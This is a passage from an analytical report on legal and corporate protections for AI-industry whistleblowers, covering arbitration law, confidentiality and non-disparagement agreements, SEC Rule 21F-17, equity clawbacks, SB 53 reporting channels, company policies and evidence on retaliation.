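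The engineers avoided arbitration through the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act (EFAA), a 2022 law that lets a person who alleges sexual harassment or assault choose court despite an earlier agreement to arbitrate. Mayer Brown's *Ninth Circuit Issues First Decision Interpreting the Ending Forced Arbitration Act* (2026) explains that the law does not apply when the dispute arose and the claims accrued before 3 March 2022. SpaceX fired the first of the engineers about three months after that date.

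On 10 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for the engineers. SpaceX had argued that the EFAA applies only if the harassment allegations could survive a motion to dismiss, an early request to throw out a claim that would fail even if its facts were true. Judge Michelle Friedland, joined by Judge Danielle Forrest, held that the complaint only has to allege sexual harassment, according to the summary in Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit* (2026). The EFAA also covers dismissals for opposing harassment.

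Judge Eric Tung dissented, warning that workers could now escape arbitration by saying "the magic words". Another federal court had already taken a similar view in a case about three workplace comments. Proskauer's *Court Limits Get Out of Arbitration Free Card for Implausible Sexual Harassment* (2026) describes that court's concern that an obviously hopeless harassment claim could defeat a valid arbitration agreement.

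Friedland's reading fits the statute better, because Congress defined a sexual harassment dispute by what the worker has "alleged". But Tung's concern is serious, because a single harassment allegation can keep many other claims in court. National Law Review's *Lost in SpaceX* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit applies the EFAA to the employee's entire case, and HR Dive reports that the Sixth Circuit does the same. A lawyer who invents a harassment claim risks sanctions, but that may not deter a lawyer who brings a weak claim in good faith.

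The EFAA can keep more than harassment claims in court. Besides harassment and discrimination, the engineers' complaint (Lieff Cabraser, *SpaceX Complaint*, 2024) includes claims under section 1102.5 and for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. An AI safety whistleblower would probably bring the same two claims.

A researcher who complained only about safety could not use this route. If she warned that a model could help someone build a biological weapon and her manager fired her for it, the dispute would not involve sexual harassment. The result would be different if the manager had also made sexual remarks to her, because her lawsuit could include both the harassment and the safety report.

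Sometimes an employee finds evidence for a harassment claim only after arbitration has begun. In *Ding v. Structure Therapeutics, Inc* (2026), Ding first brought claims over her national origin and her treatment as a victim of domestic violence. She then obtained evidence that led her to believe her sex was a reason for her treatment, including an email in which the chief executive gave two men as examples of his ideal candidate for her job. The Ninth Circuit held that she could move to court because she had not knowingly given up a harassment claim. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because she thought Ding had already made her choice by starting arbitration.

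The SpaceX case now returns to the trial judge, and SpaceX can still challenge every claim. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' collective action, dropped its own complaint about the engineers' dismissals in February 2026, after another agency claimed jurisdiction over SpaceX.

### What a confidentiality agreement can forbid

In a confidentiality agreement, an employee promises not to reveal certain information. In a non-disparagement agreement, she promises not to criticise the company, which can rule out even opinions based entirely on public facts. Companies often offer departing employees money in return for both promises.

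An AI company has good reasons to keep some things secret. It can generally forbid engineers from giving an unreleased model's design to a rival or posting its weights online, and it can usually enforce a promise not to discuss technical plans with journalists.

A company cannot use a confidentiality agreement to prevent an employee from reporting a crime to the authorities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person from liability under trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act would help an engineer who needs to attach test results to a report that her company is defrauding investors. It would not help her if the danger she disclosed broke no law, or if she sent the results to a private evaluator such as METR.

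Besides SB 53's ban on contracts that silence employees, California has since 2022 generally prohibited exit agreements that prevent workers from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, even in public. Whether the unlawful release of a dangerous model counts as an act "in the workplace" is open to argument, so the 2022 law may not protect a departing researcher who criticises her company's products.

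### Rule 21F-17 and the effect of unenforceable promises

Employees may obey a confidentiality agreement even if no court would enforce it. US Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Lori Trahan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to examine this problem. GAO interviewed officials at four agencies and specialists from six organisations with experience of whistleblowing.

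Most of the specialists told GAO that broad or unclear agreements can discourage reports, because employees may not know that a promise is unenforceable and so may fear breaking it (*Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, 2026). Two said the cost of asking a lawyer can also be a deterrent. Another said whistleblowers may fear being shut out of their whole field more than losing one job. That fear would make particular sense in an industry with only a few leading companies.

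Sayidali and colleagues cite the GAO report as finding that broad agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. This fairly summarizes what the specialists believed, but GAO did not measure how many employees had stayed silent. That number would be hard to obtain because people who obey these agreements rarely tell anyone what they would have reported.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action that impedes someone from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can penalise a company merely for using a restrictive agreement. In the first such case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality statement that it gave to witnesses in internal investigations, although the SEC knew of no one who had stayed silent because of it.

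GAO counted 32 actions for impeding whistleblowers between 2011 and November 2024, including 11 in the 2024 financial year, the most in any year. J.P. Morgan Securities paid the largest penalty, $18 million, over agreements with its customers. The rule protects outsiders as well as employees.

The rule applies to private companies too, so OpenAI cannot use a contract to keep an employee from telling the SEC that the company misled investors. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

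Rule 21F-17 has two large gaps for AI safety staff. It protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it does not stop a company from forbidding a researcher to warn the public about a dangerous model. The SEC also cannot reverse a dismissal, as its officials told GAO. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to write a similar rule for AI, which would let an agency act before anyone risks speaking out. That seems more useful to frightened employees than a defence they can use only after the company has sued them.

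Other agencies have weaker tools. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, considers contracts unenforceable if they impede its investigations, but it cannot protect people who report to it from retaliation. OSHA generally acts against a confidentiality agreement only if the employer uses it to retaliate, but it refuses to approve settlements that prevent workers from reporting to the government in the future.

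Those settlements are another reason few valid claims reach a public hearing. GAO counted 891 OSHA retaliation complaints that ended in the worker's favor in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 868 settled, and OSHA found reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated in the other 23.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value. An employee typically receives a grant that vests, meaning she earns it, over several years. She normally loses any unvested equity when she leaves.

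A former employee of a private company also needs a way to sell her equity. The company may arrange a tender offer, in which investors buy equity from staff at a set price. Because the company controls when these sales happen and who may take part, it can leave her with equity that is valuable on paper but that she cannot sell. A clawback is more drastic because the company takes back or cancels the equity.

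In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel former employees' vested equity or exclude them from tender offers. Daniel Kokotajlo faced both risks when he refused to sign the company's lifelong non-disparagement agreement that year.

In his apology, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return. CNBC reported in June 2024 that current and former employees would be able to take part in tender offers on equal terms.

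These changes removed the immediate threat, but they came from public pressure. Kokotajlo would have struggled to use retaliation law, because OpenAI had not dismissed him for making a report. It had threatened his equity because he would not promise to stay silent. He could have argued that the threat was unlawful or breached his contract, but he would have had to risk nearly $2 million in vested equity to test that argument.

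### Lost pay and lost equity

Suppose the evaluation lead in the worked example earned a salary of $300,000 and received equity worth $2.4 million at the time of the grant, vesting evenly over four years. The company dismisses her after two years, when half has vested. The equity's price has doubled by then and does not change afterward. She is out of work for a year, then takes a job with the same salary but no equity. Her case ends two years after her dismissal.

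| Loss | Amount |
|---|---:|
| One year's salary | $300,000 |
| Equity that would have vested in the next two years | $2,400,000 |
| Vested equity, if the company cancels it | $2,400,000 |
| **Total** | **$5,100,000** |

Her lost salary is about 6% of the total. A statute that doubles back pay would give her $600,000 if "back pay" meant salary alone. If it also included the equity that would have vested, she would receive $5.4 million, not counting any claim for equity that had already vested.

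Under current law, a dismissed employee can recover the value of her unvested equity, but she has to prove that value. Sarbanes-Oxley provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", and damages for California's public-policy tort cover all the harm that the dismissal caused. In *Greene v. Safeway Stores* (2000), an age discrimination case, a federal appeals court upheld damages for gains that a dismissed executive had missed on his stock options. Reinstatement could also restart the vesting of her equity.

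The company would probably argue that she might have resigned or been lawfully dismissed before the equity vested. It would also subtract any equity from a new employer. If the company is private, it can call its future value speculative, although a recent tender offer would be good evidence of the share price. This argument is weaker for Anthropic and SpaceX, whose shares now have a public market price.

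Vested equity should be easier for a dismissed employee to recover than unvested equity because she has already earned it. But if her contract lets the company cancel it, she may have to show that the cancellation was itself retaliation for a protected report. The loss from being excluded from a tender offer is harder to value, since she still owns the equity and might sell it later at a higher price.

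Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI whistleblower bills before Congress cover clawbacks. They propose adding a sentence that expressly makes clawbacks unlawful retaliation. That would help the evaluation lead if the company cancelled her equity because of her report. To protect someone in Kokotajlo's position, Congress would also need to stop companies from making vested equity depend on a promise of silence, and to cover exclusion from tender offers as well as cancellation.

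## How companies can separate the dismissal decision from the executive criticised

A company can make retaliation less likely by not letting the executive a worker criticised control what happens to her afterwards. The most important questions are who receives her report, who investigates it, who may dismiss her, and who can stop a dismissal. California law and the AI companies' own policies deal mainly with receiving and investigating reports.

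### SB 53's internal channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The report can concern a danger that meets the act's catastrophic-risk standard, or a breach of its safety and transparency rules. The process has four steps:

1. The employee submits her report without giving her name. She must believe in good faith that it reveals such a danger or breach.
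2. The company updates her every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
4. If she accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share does not apply to that person.

LawAI considers the quarterly reports the most important of these features because they show the board what employees are worried about and whether managers are responding. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an anonymous channel with monthly updates, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

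The exclusion in the last step is narrow. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes it as an exception to the quarterly summaries. It removes the company's duty to tell the accused executive but does not expressly forbid the company to tell him. It also does not stop him from running the channel, choosing the investigator or dismissing the employee.

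The exclusion also applies only if the report makes an accusation. The evaluation lead in the worked example reported a failed test and accused nobody. If she had used the anonymous channel and the vice president was a corporate officer, the company would have had to share her report with him. She could have avoided this by writing that he was pushing ahead with the release in breach of the company's safety framework.

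SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" reporting process, and LawAI points out that employees may not trust one run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company. The act also doesn't bar a company from trying to find out who made a report, which may be easy if only a few people can use the process. It bans retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause for her belief, so an employee can use the process in good faith and still have no retaliation claim under the act.

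Anonymity also makes it harder for a dismissed employee to prove that the company knew who made the report. She should keep her case number and a dated copy of the report so that she can at least prove she made it.

### OpenAI's policy

In its published policy on raising concerns, dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first. They can also go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous "Integrity Line", through which Compliance can ask questions without learning who the reporter is.

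If the company classifies the report as a misconduct allegation, it checks for conflicts of interest and then usually assigns the report to Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team. The investigator reports the findings "to the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". The conflict check achieves little if that manager answers to the executive under investigation.

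If the report raises a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the report to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this is "not considered a formal investigation". At a company with such a policy, Compliance could close the evaluation lead's report after concluding that the vice president was the right person to decide on the release.

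The policy treats retaliation as misconduct, so a complaint about it can lead to a formal investigation. The company may also contact the worker 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has retaliated against her. But the policy's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is how an executive would describe a file he had built against a whistleblower. The policy has no rule on who may dismiss someone who has made a report, and does not require anyone to review the dismissal beforehand.

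AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI finds that the policy at least partly addresses eight of the 13 recommendations it sent OpenAI on an earlier version. AIWI also notes that the policy does not promise quarterly reports to officers and directors, a separate process when a report accuses senior leaders, or an appeal. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report her own vice president cannot tell from the policy whether it does.

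### Other companies' policies

Anthropic has published a narrower policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the 2024 version of that framework, staff could report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised a way to take reports about that officer to the board.

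Google, Meta and xAI have not published full whistleblowing policies, but they have answered questions from Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Google listed board members, an ethics officer and an outside party among those who can receive reports, while xAI listed managers, the legal department, human resources and public authorities (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

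Meta told the institute in 2026 that it was developing a new procedure for AI risks. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk. This is a poor design if the chief AI officer is responsible for the model an employee is worried about, because the employee's report would go to the person she is criticising.

The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on several measures, including these:

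| Company | Separate channel for reports about executives | Right to appeal | Average across all measures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Google | 10 | 5 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

These scores are rough. The institute gave no points where it had no information, and Google earned most of its points by describing rules that outsiders cannot read. OpenAI scored zero on whether investigators can exchange messages with anonymous reporters, although its policy provides for this. Its score of 10 for having a separate channel also seems generous, since AIWI found none in the policy.

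All five companies told the institute that the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers without asking management's permission. This power is valuable only if those managers cannot punish the investigators. None of the institute's measures covers who may dismiss a whistleblower or who can stop the dismissal. The closest measure is whether a company monitors for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation, and every company scored zero on it.

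### The warnings about model testing at OpenAI

In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the *New York Times* article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees had written emails saying that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They reported that the warnings reached top executives and changed nothing, months before the attack on Hugging Face.

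According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. Staff also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions.

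Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took all security reports seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. He added that it had slowed some AI development, was strengthening security in research and testing, and recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its security practices.

The newspaper did not report that OpenAI punished either employee, so its account is not evidence of retaliation. It does suggest that a reporting channel is of limited use if reports go no further than executives who are also trying to meet a release date. A board safety committee could have asked whether the schedule justified the risk. It is not known whether the two employees tried to reach it.

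### What prosecutors look for

US prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* lists questions for them to ask, and in September 2024 the department added questions about retaliation. Prosecutors should ask whether the company has an anti-retaliation policy and trains staff on that policy and on whistleblower law. If the company disciplined several people for the same misconduct, they should also ask whether it treated those who had reported the misconduct differently from those who had not.

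Under older parts of the guidance, which deal with independence, prosecutors should ask how the company keeps its investigations objective, whether compliance staff can go directly to the board, and whether senior managers sit in on their meetings with the board. Prosecutors should also ask whether the company tests if employees know about its hotline and feel comfortable using it.

These questions matter only when a company is already under criminal investigation. A prosecutor looking into false statements to investors, for example, would have reason to distrust a programme that let an executive dismiss the engineer who reported those statements. The same records could help the company claim good faith under *Kolstad* in a discrimination case. The guidance does not require a company to take the dismissal decision away from the executive.

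### Directors' and officers' duties in Delaware

Delaware law also requires directors to try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to them. The court described this duty in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million over allegations that it gave doctors illegal payments for referring patients, and its shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. Directors are liable only for a very serious failure, such as having no reporting system at all or consciously ignoring warnings from the one they have.

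Shareholders rarely win these cases, but their chances are better when the danger is central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. Shareholders of an AI company could make a similar argument if its board had no regular way of hearing about dangerous test results.

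In *In re McDonald's Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, within their own areas of responsibility. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed women himself. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem.

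Under the ruling, the head of human resources at an AI company probably has a duty to tell the chief executive or the board if they notice that one vice president keeps dismissing people soon after those people report safety problems. Deliberately ignoring the pattern could be a breach of duty.

These duties do little for the dismissed worker, because shareholders bring claims for breach on the company's behalf and any damages usually go to the company. Delaware's rules also apply only to companies incorporated there, and SpaceX, for instance, no longer is.

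### A review before dismissal

Under *Staub* and *Reeves*, a second signature does not protect a company if the second person relies on what a hostile manager supplied. A review has a better chance of breaking the chain if it works like this:

1. Somebody outside the executive's part of the company receives safety reports and keeps a confidential list of who made them.
2. Human resources sends every proposed dismissal to that person, who checks it against the list. Human resources never sees the list.
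3. If the worker is on it, the dismissal waits. The executive may give his reasons in writing, but he does not choose the reviewer, the witnesses or the penalty.
4. The reviewer collects the evidence independently, hears the worker, and compares her with colleagues who had similar records and made no report.
5. The reviewer blocks the dismissal unless that evidence justifies it and the company would have dismissed someone who had made no report.
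6. Only independent directors can overrule the reviewer.

In the worked example, human resources looked at the evaluation lead's file and raised no objection. Under this procedure, the reviewer would check the project records for the missed deadlines, read the performance reviews written before the failed test, and ask whether other managers had dismissed people for similar delays. If the vice president had invented the deadlines, the reviewer would probably find out before the chief executive signed anything.

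Some cases require action before the review is finished. If a company has good reason to think an engineer is copying model weights, for example, it can cut off her access immediately but keep paying her and let her equity continue to vest until then.

The procedure would give the company much better evidence for the same-decision defence, but it would not guarantee a win in court.

The reviewer has to know about the report to check for retaliation. A company's lawyers might object that if the reviewer then approves the dismissal, the company can no longer say the decision-maker was unaware of the report. This is a real disadvantage, but after *Reeves* it is usually a small one.

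The procedure also doesn't work for an employee who reported anonymously, because her name is not on the list. She would have to identify herself to the reviewer in confidence, though perhaps not until she heard that her job was at risk.

### When the chief executive controls the reviewers

The most serious objection is that the procedure may depend on the chief executive. The heads of compliance, legal and human resources usually report to the chief executive, who can influence their pay and careers. If a worker has accused the chief executive, these department heads may find it hard to rule in the worker's favour, however carefully they follow the steps.

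A board can reduce the problem by having the reviewer report to a committee of independent directors. It can give that committee sole power to remove the reviewer or cut the reviewer's pay, and let the committee hire outside lawyers who do no other work for management. Listed companies already have a partial model in their audit committees, which must set up procedures for confidential, anonymous complaints about accounting. A similar committee could hear complaints about AI safety.

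Requiring a committee to approve dismissals still fails if the chief executive controls the board, as a founder with most of the votes may, because he can replace members who refuse. The worker then needs help from someone he cannot remove, such as a judge. SB 53 lets her ask a court for a temporary order, but she usually has to find a lawyer and go to court just as she loses her income.

Outside auditors might also help. On 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it commits the companies to internal controls, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. If the auditors could also see personnel records, they could check each year what had happened to everyone who reported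 a safety concern. But the accord is voluntary, and such checks would come too late to stop a particular dismissal.

### Evidence on whether protection works

Workers rarely won early cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the act's first three years. Workers won 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to a hearing. Moberly attributed these low rates partly to officials reading the act too narrowly and misapplying its burden of proof, which is supposed to favour workers.

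These figures do not measure how many of the losing workers had suffered retaliation. Employers may have settled the strongest claims, which would lower the win rate among the rest. The study also predates *Murray* and the 2010 amendments to the act. It is still a useful warning that workers may win few cases even under a generous statute.

AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI adds that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. That may be true, but the 90% figure does not prove it. Most employees probably tell their employer first, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if reporting to a regulator were just as dangerous. A fair comparison would need the number of people who reported in each way and kept their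 jobs.

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), gives better evidence that the cost of retaliation affects whether employees report. Employees filed more workplace safety complaints with OSHA when their state raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. This is more convincing than asking people whether they would report, because it measures what they did, and states did not raise benefits to encourage complaints.

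The result may not carry over directly to AI companies. Unemployment benefits would make little difference to a researcher who stands to lose millions of dollars in equity. If money affects her decision to report in the same way, protecting her equity and paying her during a review should matter much more. Neither measure would remove the fear of never working in the industry again, which could also keep her quiet.

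There is little public data on how AI companies' staff respond to these risks. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues, according to KJZZ, but they could not measure it. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies in its index zero for tracking how well their reporting systems work, including how often retaliation occurs. It recommends an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company could run one every year and publish the results by department, leaving out departments too small to keep answers anonymous. The board could then see which executives' staff were afraid to speak.
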